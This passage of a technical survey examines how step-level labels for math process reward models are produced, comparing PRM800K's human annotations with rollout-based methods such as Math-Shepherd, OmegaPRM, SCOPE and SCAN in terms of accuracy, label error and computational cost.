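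For these checks, the researchers marked the steps that a labeller could reasonably call incorrect. The checks therefore measured whether labellers found errors, but not whether they agreed on which steps were positive and which were neutral. That distinction is uncertain for the second step in the annotated record, a plan to factor both numbers into primes. The plan sets the direction for the whole solution, so another labeller might have given it +1.

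The 75% threshold was only an entry requirement, and the paper doesn't report how well the admitted labellers did on average. Unlike DeepMind's study, it also doesn't give a rate of agreement between labellers. Readers can calculate one from the released files, because every labeller received the same check problems and each record includes an anonymous identifier for the labeller.

### Errors and biases that remain

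There are few later estimates of the labels' accuracy. Zeng and colleagues cite a figure of around 80% for PRM800K and compare it with about 75% for the labels from their language model judge. The 75% is a share of whole solutions, so the 80% presumably is too. Whether the figure refers to solutions or individual labels matters because a solution in PRM800K has 10.7 labels on average. If 80% of solutions have no labelling mistakes, and mistakes are independent, then about 98% of individual labels are right (0.98^10.7 ≈ 0.8). If 80% of individual labels were right, only about 9% of solutions would have no labelling mistakes.

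Disagreement between annotators is also a problem outside this dataset. Uesato and colleagues lost about 20% of their data when they removed unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) still describes high agreement on step labels as difficult to achieve.

The way Lightman and colleagues collected the data suggests where the labels may be wrong. Their labellers mostly read solutions that a PRM had scored highly, so the errors in them are likely to be subtle ones that people also overlook. A labeller who misses the first error may mark a later step instead and leave the faulty one with a positive label. Labellers may also have sometimes withheld a positive label from a sound step. After a few dozen solutions, they would have noticed that almost all of them reached a wrong answer, and they could compare each one with the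 correct answer, which gave them a reason to keep looking until something seemed wrong. The paper measures neither effect.

The finished PRM overlooks some subtle errors. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to have the same contents at the end. The solution counts five favourable outcomes in 30, one for each colour that Alice could move and Bob could return, and gets a probability of 1/6. But Bob has two balls of that colour to choose from, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the probability is 1/3. The PRM accepted the count of five. The example doesn't show whether the PRM's training labels contained the same kind of oversight or the model failed to learn from good labels.

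Another limitation is that every solution came from a single policy and used a single format. A PRM trained on these solutions gets no training examples of other models' errors and typical patterns.

Even so, the labels have compared well with automatic ones. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* reports that a Mistral-7B model trained on PRM800K judged steps better than the same model trained on Math-Shepherd, which covers about six times as many solutions. Zhang and colleagues found that training on PRM800K made a model better at locating errors than training on their own, larger set of rollout labels.

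### The PRM against the ORM

Lightman and colleagues tested the PRM on the 500 problems they had kept back, with 1,860 solutions to each. Choosing solutions with the PRM solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead over both grew as the number of solutions increased.

When the researchers divided the problems into five groups by difficulty, the PRM outperformed the ORM in every group. On the easiest problems, the ORM got slightly worse when it had more solutions to choose from, while the PRM did not. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the reward model scores highly, and with the ORM this outweighed the benefit of having more correct ones.

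Lightman and colleagues picked several problems to show the PRM at its best. One was to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which equals −√3. The policy solved it in 0.1% of its attempts, or about two of the 1,860. Majority voting had practically no chance of choosing that answer, but the PRM ranked a correct solution first. The example also illustrates the difference between correctness and success probability. An accurate forecast of the policy's success would start at 0.001 and stay low until the solution was past the difficult part, whereas a PRM that has learned to judge whether each step is correct can give high scores from the first line.

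These results compare the best models the researchers could make with each kind of supervision, so they do not isolate the effect of step labels. The ORM learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, more than ten times as many as PRM800K contains, and the two training sets had no solutions in common. Training both models on PRM800K would have handicapped the ORM, because so few of the solutions in PRM800K reach the correct answer. Lightman and colleagues tried adding those solutions to the ORM's random ones, but the ORM did not improve. Some of the PRM's advantage could therefore come from training on carefully selected solutions.

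A second test used exams that appeared after OpenAI compiled GPT-4's pretraining data, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The exams were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and two contests from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). Each method chose from 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
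|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

(The paper's text speaks of 224 questions, but the numbers for the individual exams add up to 234.)

The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, and its slightly higher total comes from the AMC problems. The PRM beat both methods on every exam, including two in subjects that PRM800K doesn't cover. Its lead over the ORM was smallest on the AMC problems, which are the closest to its training data. Each exam had only 45 to 84 questions, so a few different answers would change these gaps noticeably.

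Later results suggest that the benefit extends little beyond physics and chemistry. Zeng and colleagues used scores from a PRM trained on PRM800K to weight a vote among 16 solutions to each question. Compared with an ordinary majority vote, this raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points in mathematics, 2.9 in physics and 2.0 in chemistry. The gain was less than 0.4 in law, history and philosophy.

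### A large PRM in place of people

To test whether step labels themselves made the difference, Lightman and colleagues needed to train reward models on identical solutions with different kinds of labels, and to repeat this with datasets of many sizes. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the large PRM instead of people to label the steps in this experiment.

The models they trained were much smaller, with about 200 times less computation in pretraining. A small policy wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and each solution got three kinds of labels:

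1. Step labels from the large PRM, up to and including the first step that it considered wrong.
2. One label for the whole solution from the large PRM, which was "correct" only if every step passed.
3. One label for the whole solution from a check of its final answer.

The large PRM tended to rate steps too favorably, so the researchers counted a step as wrong if the model gave a negative label a probability above 20%. They admit this threshold is arbitrary.

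In a best-of-500 test, the small models trained on step labels did clearly better than those trained on either kind of whole-solution label at every dataset size. The large PRM's whole-solution labels worked better than the final-answer check's because the PRM can reject solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, which the answer check approves. Lightman and colleagues regard the PRM's whole-solution labels as the fairer baseline because they think MATH has an unusually large number of such solutions. But they leave the choice to the reader, since an answer check is the plainest form of outcome supervision.

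The researchers attribute the remaining advantage of step labels over whole-solution labels from the same source to easier credit assignment, since the reward model doesn't have to infer where a failed solution went wrong. On hard problems, a whole-solution label provides very little information. If 95% of the solutions to a problem are wrong, learning that a particular one is wrong provides 0.07 bits (−log₂ 0.95). If its first error is equally likely to be in any of ten steps, learning where it is adds 3.3 bits (log₂ 10). In his talk, Lightman suggested that an ORM might close this gap with much more data.

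The experiment is good evidence that knowing the location of an error helps, but weaker evidence about human labels. The large PRM was trained on human labels, but it makes mistakes of its own, such as the one about the coloured balls, and passes them on to the small models. Its mistakes may also follow patterns that are easier for another language model to learn than the less regular mistakes of many different people. Lightman and colleagues say that a large reward model can reliably approximate human supervision, but they do not report how often its labels agree with a person's.

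The same experiment may explain why DeepMind found that both kinds of feedback worked about equally well on GSM8K. Here too, a small number of step labels and a large number of outcome labels gave similar results, and the step labels did better only as their number grew.

An "alignment tax" is the performance that a model loses when its developers make it safer, and a high tax would tempt developers to skip the safety work. Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision has a negative tax. They consider it safer than rewarding results alone because it rewards reasoning that people have approved, and it also solved more problems. Their experiments don't fully support this claim. They trained only reward models and left the policy unchanged, so they couldn't show how a policy would reason after being rewarded for its steps. The final-answer test also didn't record whether the chosen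 solutions were free of faulty steps.

### What the labels cost

Lightman and colleagues also used the large PRM to estimate how much labelling they had saved through active learning, which means picking the examples whose labels should improve the model most. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more per problem. Of the solutions they selected for labelling, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest. From the slopes of lines fitted to the results, they estimate that this made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. By that estimate, the 800,000 labels in PRM800K would be as useful as about two million labels on randomly chosen solutions.

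The estimate may not apply directly to PRM800K. The researchers retrained the PRM between rounds when making PRM800K, but when they tried this in the small experiment, training became unstable for reasons they couldn't find, and the resulting models were no better. The advantage also seemed to shrink in the largest dataset, where they selected 200 solutions out of 1,000 and had less variety to choose from. The estimate is also based on the number of labelled solutions, not the time spent labelling them. A person probably takes longer to find the error in a convincing solution than in a clumsy one, whereas the large PRM needs the same computation for both. In his talk, Lightman described the improvement as "a little bit better, but not a lot better".

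The paper calls the data collection expensive but gives no price, wage or number of hours. In his talk, Lightman says only that the work paid a little more than a teaching assistant job. The released data include the time spent labeling each solution. If the 4 minutes and 38 seconds in the annotated record were typical, labeling all 101,599 solutions would have taken about 7,900 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person. A single record chosen to explain the file format is a poor basis for an estimate, but anyone with the files can add up the actual times.

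Lightman was more concerned about how the cost grows. Twice as many human labels cost about twice as much, and harder problems require labellers with rarer skills. For problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, he said, OpenAI would need people who can judge solutions at that level. Human step labels do have an advantage on the many olympiad problems that ask for a proof, because a proof has no final answer for a program to check, but a person can still judge it line by line.

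## Rollout labels: Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM

Rollout labels avoid the cost of human annotators, but they require problems with an answer key. In 2023, Wang and colleagues used rollouts to build Math-Shepherd, a dataset of labelled solutions to problems from GSM8K and MATH.

### How Math-Shepherd labels a solution

The procedure has four stages:

1. Two language models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, each write 15 solutions to every training problem, and a program removes the duplicates.
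2. The program cuts each solution into steps.
3. A completer writes eight endings from each step onward.
4. The program compares the eight final answers with the answer key and gives the step a hard or a soft label.

The completer was LLemma-7B, an open model for mathematics. Wang and colleagues had trained it further on MetaMATH, an enlarged collection of GSM8K and MATH problems. They labelled about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. At six steps per solution and eight rollouts per step, that is roughly 21 million rollouts.

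Wang and colleagues judge a step by its potential to lead to the right answer because, they argue, the purpose of reasoning is to reach a well-founded conclusion. After each step, their PRM produces one of two special tokens, which stand for "has potential" and "no potential". They trained it on hard labels because two tokens fit the ordinary training procedure for language models, but soft labels worked about equally well.

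### The audit of 160 steps

A label for a step's potential may still agree with a human judgment of correctness most of the time. Wang and colleagues checked this by labelling 160 steps from the GSM8K training set by hand. With four rollouts per step, the hard labels matched these manual labels on 86% of the steps. Agreement fell with more rollouts, which they attributed to false positives.

The 86% comes from only 160 steps, so sampling error alone makes anything from about 81% to 91% plausible. The steps were also easy to label, because correct steps and useful steps are nearly always the same on GSM8K. MATH supplied more than half of the dataset's solutions but none of the audited steps. The 86% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the steps were correct. If three quarters were, a program that marked every step correct would score 75%.

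The audited labels also came from a different completer than the one that made the dataset. The 86% figure is for labels made by LLaMA2-70B with four rollouts, whereas the dataset was made by LLemma-7B, a model a tenth the size, with eight. Wang and colleagues found that larger completers gave better labels, so the published labels are probably somewhat less accurate than 86%, even on GSM8K. The effect of size may be small on problems this simple, though, since a completer with 13 billion parameters reached 85.0%.

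Training the completer on the audited problems had a clearer effect. When the researchers removed those problems from its training data, its labels matched the human ones markedly less well. They concluded that a completer should see the questions in advance. That is easy to arrange for a fixed set of training problems, but the result suggests that the labels would be worse on problems new to the completer.

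Rollout labels did agree with the human labels more often than labels from older automatic methods. One older method uses a language model to check whether a step has the same meaning as a step in a reference solution, and marks it correct if it does. Another compares the numbers in the two steps. Their labels matched the human labels on 75.6% and 75.0% of the steps, respectively, about ten points below the rollout labels from a completer of similar size.

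### Math-Shepherd against PRM800K

In best-of-256 tests on 500 MATH problems, the Math-Shepherd PRM outperformed both majority voting and an ORM for all three large models that wrote the solutions.

| Solutions written by | Majority voting | ORM | Math-Shepherd PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% |
| LLemma-34B | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% |

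On GSM8K the PRM's lead over the ORM was only 0.7 to 1.4 points. The PRM also had to be large enough for the job. When a reward model with 7 billion parameters chose among solutions from a model with 70 billion, it did worse than majority voting. (As a reward in reinforcement learning, the PRM also raised the accuracy of the policy.)

An example that Wang and colleagues chose to show the PRM at its best also shows that it learned to estimate a step's potential to lead to the right answer, rather than whether the step is correct. In a question from a Hungarian school-leaving exam, the first term of an arithmetic sequence is 18, and its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The PRM picked a solution that correctly gives the 13th term as −18. But the second step of that solution gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30*d*, where *d* is the common difference, and the correct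 sum is 108 + 15*d*. The solution presumably still found the right value of *d* because both sums contained the same error, which cancelled when it set them equal. The PRM scored the incorrect step 0.85, which is reasonable only as an estimate of potential.

Wang and colleagues also report that a reward model trained on Math-Shepherd chose better among LLaMA2-70B's solutions to MATH problems than one trained on PRM800K. They offer two explanations. GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, so a model trained on them had seen few of the mistakes that LLaMA models make, and Math-Shepherd was about four times larger. (That ratio fits the MATH solutions alone, 270,000 against 75,000.) Neither explanation is that rollout labels are more accurate. In the limitations section, they add that the mismatch between GPT-4's and LLaMA's solutions may have made PRM800K ineffective in this test, and that the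 effect of noise in their own labels is still undetermined.

Later comparisons didn't reproduce the advantage. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) used PRM scores to weight a vote among 64 solutions. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) used its own small PRMs, all trained from the same starting model, to choose the best of 128 solutions. Both used the same 500 MATH problems.

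| Test | Solutions written by | PRM trained on Math-Shepherd | PRM trained on PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, weighted vote | Gemini Pro | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| Luo and colleagues, weighted vote | Gemma 2 27B | 57.4% | 57.2% |
| Sun, Du and colleagues, best-of-128 | Gemma 2 2B | 34.6% | 35.8% |
| Sun, Du and colleagues, best-of-128 | Phi-3-mini | 48.8% | 56.2% |
| Sun, Du and colleagues, best-of-128 | Gemma 2 9B | 55.8% | 62.2% |

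None of the solutions in either dataset came from these models, so neither dataset had the advantage that Math-Shepherd may have had in the original test. In this test, PRM800K did about as well as Math-Shepherd in the vote and better in best-of-128, although it is the smaller dataset. Luo and colleagues also used Math-Shepherd's procedure to label Gemini Pro's own solutions, but the resulting PRM did no better on Gemini Pro's MATH solutions than an unweighted vote, even though the training and test solutions came from the same model.

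Sun, Du and colleagues ran the first-error test on their PRMs. The PRM trained on PRM800K scored 41.1 on average, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd scored 26.6. On GSM8K alone, the Math-Shepherd PRM scored higher, at 48.9 against 34.0, so the audit covered the kind of problem on which Math-Shepherd's labels work best.

### OmegaPRM: finding the first error by bisection

Math-Shepherd runs eight rollouts for every step. Luo and colleagues noted that training needs labels only up to the first error, and they designed OmegaPRM to find that error by testing fewer steps. It takes a solution with a wrong final answer and runs rollouts from the midpoint. If any rollout reaches the correct answer, it assumes the first half is correct and searches the second half for the error; otherwise, it searches the first half. It repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left.

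Take an invented solution with 16 steps and its first error in step 11, with eight rollouts per test:

| Rollouts start after step | Rollouts that succeed | Where the first error can still be |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 of 8 | steps 9 to 16 |
| 12 | 0 of 8 | steps 9 to 12 |
| 10 | 1 of 8 | step 11 or 12 |
| 11 | 0 of 8 | step 11 |

Bisection uses 32 rollouts for its four tests, whereas testing all 16 steps uses 128. In general, the number of rollouts grows with *k* log₂ *M* for bisection and *kM* for testing every step, where *k* is the number of rollouts per test and *M* the number of steps. A fairer comparison is with testing the steps in order and stopping at the first failure, which here takes 11 tests and 88 rollouts. If the error were in step 2, this method would need only 16 rollouts, fewer than bisection.

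Sun, Du and colleagues measured the saving on 800 wrong solutions that averaged about ten steps. Testing the steps in order took 4,204 tests, about five per solution, while bisection took 2,620, just over three per solution. With bisection, the completers generated 45% fewer tokens, a much smaller saving than the fourfold one in the 16-step example.

### When a rollout recovers from an error

Bisection works only if every test before the first error succeeds and every test after it fails. Luo and colleagues state this as an assumption that there are no false positives or negatives. Under this assumption, no rollout that starts after an error can reach the correct answer.

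Suppose the policy makes an arithmetic slip in step 6 of 16, and one of the eight rollouts from step 8 corrects it and reaches the right answer. The method then treats steps 1 to 8 as correct, including the faulty step 6, and doesn't check them again. It searches the second half and stops at a step from which no rollout recovers, say step 11, which it labels 0 even if nothing new has gone wrong there.

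Testing every step can also miss the slip, but each test affects only one label. All eight rollouts from step 6 might have failed, and step 6 would then have been labeled 0 regardless of the result at step 8. Bisection saves rollouts by skipping the test at step 6, so one lucky rollout can determine the labels of eight steps. Such luck is common even when each rollout has only a 10% chance of correcting the slip, because at least one of eight will then do so 57% of the time.

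The opposite error also sends the search the wrong way. If steps 1 to 8 are correct but the rest of the problem is so hard that all eight rollouts fail, bisection moves into the first half and places an error where there is none. To reduce both kinds of error, Luo and colleagues removed problems that were too easy or too hard for the policy. They also trained their main PRM on soft labels, so a tested step with one success in eight is labeled 0.125 instead of 1. The direction of the search still depends only on whether any rollout succeeds.

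A stricter test can make bisection less sensitive to a single recovery. Sun, Du and colleagues compare the success rate after a step with the success rate from the bare problem, weighting both rates by the probabilities of the rollouts. A step passes only if the ratio of the first rate to the second is above 0.5. On a problem that the completer solves 80% of the time, one success in eight is far too few. When setting the threshold, they examined 1,000 human-labelled steps from PRM800K and found that some of the steps marked wrong still led to successful rollouts. A slip that rollouts usually correct would still pass, though, because the ratio measures the success of the rollouts.

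### Reusing rollouts in a tree

Math-Shepherd discards its rollouts after counting the successes, but OmegaPRM keeps them so that it can look for the first error in those with a wrong final answer. The stored rollouts form a tree with the problem at the root. Each branching point is a partial solution that the method has tested, and its branches are different ways to continue.

The method prefers wrong rollouts from points where most rollouts succeed, because there the policy made a mistake that it usually avoids. Luo and colleagues took the idea from the "convincing wrong-answer" solutions in PRM800K, with the success rate in place of the PRM's score. For a rollout *r* from a partial solution *s*, the preference is

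$$Q(s,r) = \alpha^{\,1-\mathrm{MC}(s)} \cdot \beta^{\,\mathrm{len}(r)/L}$$

where MC(*s*) is the share of rollouts from *s* that succeed and len(*r*) is the length of the rollout in tokens. With the constants they used (α = 0.5, β = 0.9, *L* = 500), a wrong rollout of 250 tokens scores 0.87 if seven of the eight rollouts from its starting point succeeded, and 0.52 if only one did. A bonus for points that the method has rarely visited keeps it from returning to the same part of the tree.

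OmegaPRM also changes what counts as a step, dividing solutions by length instead of at line breaks. Each piece is about a sixteenth as long as the average solution, so it can end in the middle of an equation. A human annotator could hardly judge whether half an equation is correct, but a completer can continue from it, so its success probability is still well defined. The label on such a piece makes sense only as a forecast of whether completions will reach the correct answer.

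Luo and colleagues applied the method to 12,000 MATH problems and trained a PRM on 1.5 million labels. When this PRM weighted the vote among 64 solutions, Gemini Pro solved 69.4% of the test problems, up from 51% with a single attempt. Most of this gain came from voting, since an unweighted vote solved 67.2%. OmegaPRM beat the PRM trained on PRM800K by 1.8 points, or nine of the 500 problems. The two training sets also differed in the source of their solutions, since Gemini Pro wrote those used for OmegaPRM but not those in PRM800K.

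A PRM trained on OmegaPRM's soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels. In Math-Shepherd, by contrast, the choice made no clear difference. *SCOPE* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) got slightly better results from hard labels, and suggests that soft labels penalise correct steps in hard problems, where few continuations reach the right answer.

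### What the computation costs

Luo and colleagues claim that OmegaPRM is 75 times as efficient as testing every step. On the same computing budget, they generated 15 million labels with OmegaPRM and 200,000 by testing every step. This difference is hard to explain from the description of the method. At eight rollouts per label, 200,000 labels require 1.6 million rollouts, so OmegaPRM would have had to produce more than nine labels per rollout to reach 15 million. Bisection reduces the number of tests by at most a factor of four when a solution is split into 16 pieces. The rest of the gain would have to come from reusing rollouts and from the way the researchers counted labels. Many labels in a tree also share the same opening steps, so they are less varied than the same number of labels on separate solutions.

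Xu and colleagues measured a much smaller gap, with OmegaPRM only about twice as fast as Math-Shepherd. To build training data for 100 problems, Math-Shepherd's procedure took 19.8 times as many GPU hours as their own method, SCOPE, and OmegaPRM took 9.8 times as many. They point out that most solutions have fewer than ten steps, so bisection can save little. Their measurement compares GPU hours on the same problems, while the figure of 75 is based on the number of labels, so both can be correct.

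SCOPE avoids extra rollouts by using solutions that begin with the same steps as rollouts for one another. A policy writes 64 solutions to each problem, and a second language model translates every step into Python code. A program then standardizes the variable names and the order of terms, so that "multiply 5 by 3" and "calculate 3 × 5" become the same code. Solutions that begin with the same steps share a path in a tree. A step's soft label is the fraction of solutions passing through it that end correctly.

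The saving makes the labels less precise. After merging, the tree still has 65.5% as many steps as the original solutions, so on average only about 1.5 solutions pass through each step. If only one solution passes through a step, the step's label is that solution's outcome. Xu and colleagues also kept only problems that the policy solved more than 75% of the time, on which a failed solution is more likely to contain a real mistake.

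The labels still work well. The PRM scored 54.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 31.5 for a published Math-Shepherd PRM and 56.5 for one trained on PRM800K. The Math-Shepherd PRM started from a different base model, so the labels may not account for the whole gap between it and the new PRM. In best-of-8 tests, the new PRM averaged 64.9%, just above majority voting at 64.7%. The paper reports an average of 63.0% for the PRM trained on PRM800K, but that PRM's scores on the six datasets average 63.9%.

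Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPSV*, save computation in another way. They train an outcome-supervised value model, as Yu and colleagues did, and then label steps by how sharply its score changes:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{f_{t+1} - f_t}{f_t}$$

Here *f*ₜ is the score after step *t*. If the score drops by half or more, the next step and all later steps get a 0. A fall from 0.8 to 0.3, for example, is a relative change of −0.625 and marks an error. Because the label depends on the change in score rather than the score itself, a correct step in a hard problem can pass even when success is unlikely, as long as the step doesn't make success much less likely. Once the model is trained, the method can also label solutions to problems without an answer key.

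Labelling a solution with rollouts required processing 2,808 tokens on GSM8K, 22 times as many as AutoPSV's 127. On MATH it required 21,626 tokens, 79 times as many as AutoPSV's 273. The ratio is larger on MATH because each rollout was longer and the solutions averaged 16 steps, which at eight rollouts per step comes to 128 rollouts per solution. These counts exclude training the model that supplies AutoPSV's scores.

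When Lu and colleagues used PRMs to choose among five solutions, the two kinds of label led to accuracies within 1.2 points of each other. AutoPSV turns an outcome-trained model's scores into step labels, which makes the scores usable for new problems. But a model retrained on those labels for GSM8K was 1.3 to 2.7 points worse at choosing answers than the outcome-trained model.

### Adjusting the number of rollouts

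Newer methods keep the rollouts but vary their number. Sun, Du and colleagues start with 16 per test and add more until at least ten succeed, up to 72 in their cost measurement. They also move the starting point of the bisection, because errors come earlier in harder problems. On the same 800 wrong solutions as before, the costs were:

| Method | Tests | Rollouts | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
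| Testing steps in order | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
| Bisection | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |
| Bisection with adjusted start and number of rollouts | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.3 million |

Moving the starting point reduced the number of tests by only 3%, so nearly all of the further saving came from running fewer rollouts per test. The comparison favors the new method because the other two used a fixed 48 rollouts. The adjusted method still averaged about 28 per test, over three times as many as Math-Shepherd or OmegaPRM.

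Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, run more rollouts for steps whose success probability is still uncertain, starting with six and allowing up to 32. Steps with an estimated success probability between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 on average, and steps below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about seven. Steps near 0.5 need more because the standard error of a proportion, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is largest there for a given number of rollouts *n*. Twenty rollouts at *p* = 0.5 and seven at *p* = 0.1 both give a standard error of about 0.11. Ma and colleagues present their method as using fewer rollouts than the fixed 16 they attribute to Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, among others, but both of those used eight.

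Allocating rollouts in this way makes soft labels more precise estimates of the success probability. It helps less with identifying correct steps that are hard to continue, because their success probability is close to 0 and the method stops early there. The accuracy results are also difficult to use as evidence, because Ma and colleagues say their training problems come from GSM8K and MATH500, and they also test the PRM on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems.

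### Rollouts and human labour

Wang and colleagues write that rollouts cost significantly less than human annotation, but they give no figures for either. The published numbers allow only a rough comparison of time per label:

| Labels | Published figure | Time per label |
|---|---|---|
| Human, PRM800K | 7 labels in 278 seconds, in one annotated record | 40 seconds of a person's time |
| Rollouts, Sun, Du and colleagues | 50,000 labels in about 260 hours on four GPUs | 75 GPU seconds |
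| Rollouts, estimate by Lu and colleagues | 750,000 solutions in 10 to 12 days | about 1 GPU second |
| Shared solutions, Xu and colleagues | 1.4 million labels in about 540 GPU hours | 1.4 GPU seconds |

The estimate by Lu and colleagues becomes one second per label if the work used all eight of their GPUs and the solutions averaged ten steps. The total given by Xu and colleagues is also uncertain, since the stages they list add up to only 472 hours. The two rollout figures differ by a factor of about 75, partly because Sun, Du and colleagues ran many more rollouts per test and used two completers. A GPU hour and an hour of a mathematician's time have different prices, and we can't calculate how much money rollouts save without knowing both.

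## Errors in rollout labels and the methods that correct them

Rollout labels disagree with human labels for three reasons: sampling error from running too few rollouts, a completer too weak to solve the problem from a correct step, and recoveries, in which the completer reaches the right answer despite a wrong step. Running more rollouts reduces only sampling error, and with hard labels it makes recoveries more likely to produce wrong labels.

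### More rollouts and hard labels

Let *p* be the success probability of a step and *N* the number of rollouts from it. All *N* rollouts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ if they are independent, and otherwise the hard label is 1:

$$\Pr(\text{hard label} = 1) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

| Success probability of the step | *N* = 4 | *N* = 8 | *N* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 57% | 81% |
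| 0.3 | 76% | 94% | 99.7% |

When one successful rollout is enough for a positive label, the chance of that label depends only on the success probability and the number of rollouts, not on whether the step is correct. Suppose a correct step in an olympiad problem and a wrong step in an easy problem both have a success probability of 0.1, the first because the rest of the problem is hard and the second because the completer rarely corrects the mistake. Going from 4 rollouts to 16 raises the chance of a positive label from 34% to 81% for both. The extra rollouts therefore reduce false negatives on the correct step and increase false positives on the wrong one by the same amount.

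With enough rollouts, a step gets a label of 1 if the completer can ever succeed from it. This probably explains why agreement with human labels fell as the number of rollouts rose in the Math-Shepherd audit.

### More rollouts and soft labels

A soft label estimated from *N* rollouts has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), where *p* is the step's true success probability. At *p* = 0.5 and *N* = 8 this is 0.18, so a soft label of 0.5 could easily come from a step whose success probability is 0.35 or 0.65. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts.

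More rollouts bring the soft label closer to *p*, but *p* itself may be far from the human label. Let *c* be 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. The expected squared distance between the soft label *p̂* and *c* has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat p-c)^2\right] = \underbrace{(p-c)^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}_{\text{variance}}$$

Only the variance depends on the number of rollouts, *N*. For the faulty step "17 × 4 = 78", take *p* = 0.25 and *c* = 0. The bias term is 0.063, and with eight rollouts the variance is 0.023. Using 64 rollouts cuts the variance to 0.003, but their sum falls only from 0.086 to 0.065. Xie and colleagues saw the same pattern in practice, with rollout labels deviating substantially from human labels regardless of the completer's ability or the number of rollouts.

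### Bias toward eventual correctness

Rollout labels favour steps that lead to a correct final answer, even when the steps themselves are wrong. *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The solution correctly writes 133 as (*x* + *y*)(*x* − *y*) but then factors it as 13 × 10, which is 130. A weak completer continues from there, gets fractions for *x* and *y*, and gives a wrong answer, so the step is labelled 0. A strong completer finds that *x* would not be a whole number, tries the factors 19 and 7 instead, and reaches the correct answer, 205, so the same step is labelled 1.

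Models that check and revise their own work make this worse. Suppose a completer reaches the right answer in 90% of rollouts from a correct step, and an uncorrected error always leads to a wrong answer. If the completer corrects the error in 5% of rollouts, the wrong step has a success probability of 0.045 and gets a positive hard label 31% of the time with eight rollouts. If it corrects the error in 30% of rollouts, the wrong step gets a positive hard label 92% of the time. If it corrects the error in 90% of rollouts, the success probabilities after the wrong and the correct step are 0.81 and 0.90, which are too close for eight rollouts to separate, so even the soft label carries almost no information about the step.

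Using a weaker completer reduces recoveries but produces more false zeros. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) encountered false zeros in *ReARTeR*, where they built a system that answers questions using retrieved documents. On difficult questions, their rollouts often all failed, so they could not use the labels to locate where a solution went wrong. They switched to a stronger model for those questions and discarded any that it also could not answer. A stronger model can reach the right answer from more correct steps, but it can also recover from more wrong ones.

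### SCAN: choosing problems that suit the completer

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often rollouts misplace the first error in *SCAN*. They ran eight rollouts from each step of the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench, using four completers of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and compared the first step that got a hard label of 0 with the first error marked by people. By this measure, the labels were wrong for 56.2% of the labelled solutions when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the completer, and for 51.8% when Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was.

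They also had each completer attempt every problem 16 times from the beginning and called its share of right answers its self-confidence. When rollouts placed the error too early, the completer usually had low self-confidence on that problem, as one would expect if it was too weak to finish the solution. With the stronger Qwen model, errors placed too late were concentrated in problems that it usually solved, while with the Llama model they were spread more evenly. On problems with high self-confidence, rollouts usually placed the error near its true position but tended to place it too late.

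SCAN therefore keeps problems that the completer usually solves. In the basic version, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct writes 64 or 128 solutions to each problem, which also gives a good estimate of its self-confidence. Solutions with the right answer get a 1 on every step without any rollouts. Only solutions with a wrong answer go through rollouts, starting at the first step and stopping at the first step from which all eight fail. Call this step *j*, let *c*ₜ be the share of rollouts that succeed from step *t*, and let *SC* be the self-confidence. The label for each step up to *j* is

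$$\hat y_t = \begin{cases}\min(c_t/SC,\,1) & \text{if } j-t\le 2\\ 1 & \text{if } j-t>2\end{cases}$$

Suppose a solution has *j* = 7 and a self-confidence of 0.8. Steps 1 to 4 are labeled 1, and step 7 is labeled 0. If four of eight rollouts succeed from step 5, its label is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. If only one of eight succeeds from step 6, its label is 0.125/0.8, or about 0.16. If the real error is in step 6 and one rollout recovered from it, 0.16 is much closer to the correct label of 0 than a hard label of 1 would be. When rollouts place an error too late, they usually miss by only a little, so softening the labels of the two steps before *j* covers many of these cases.

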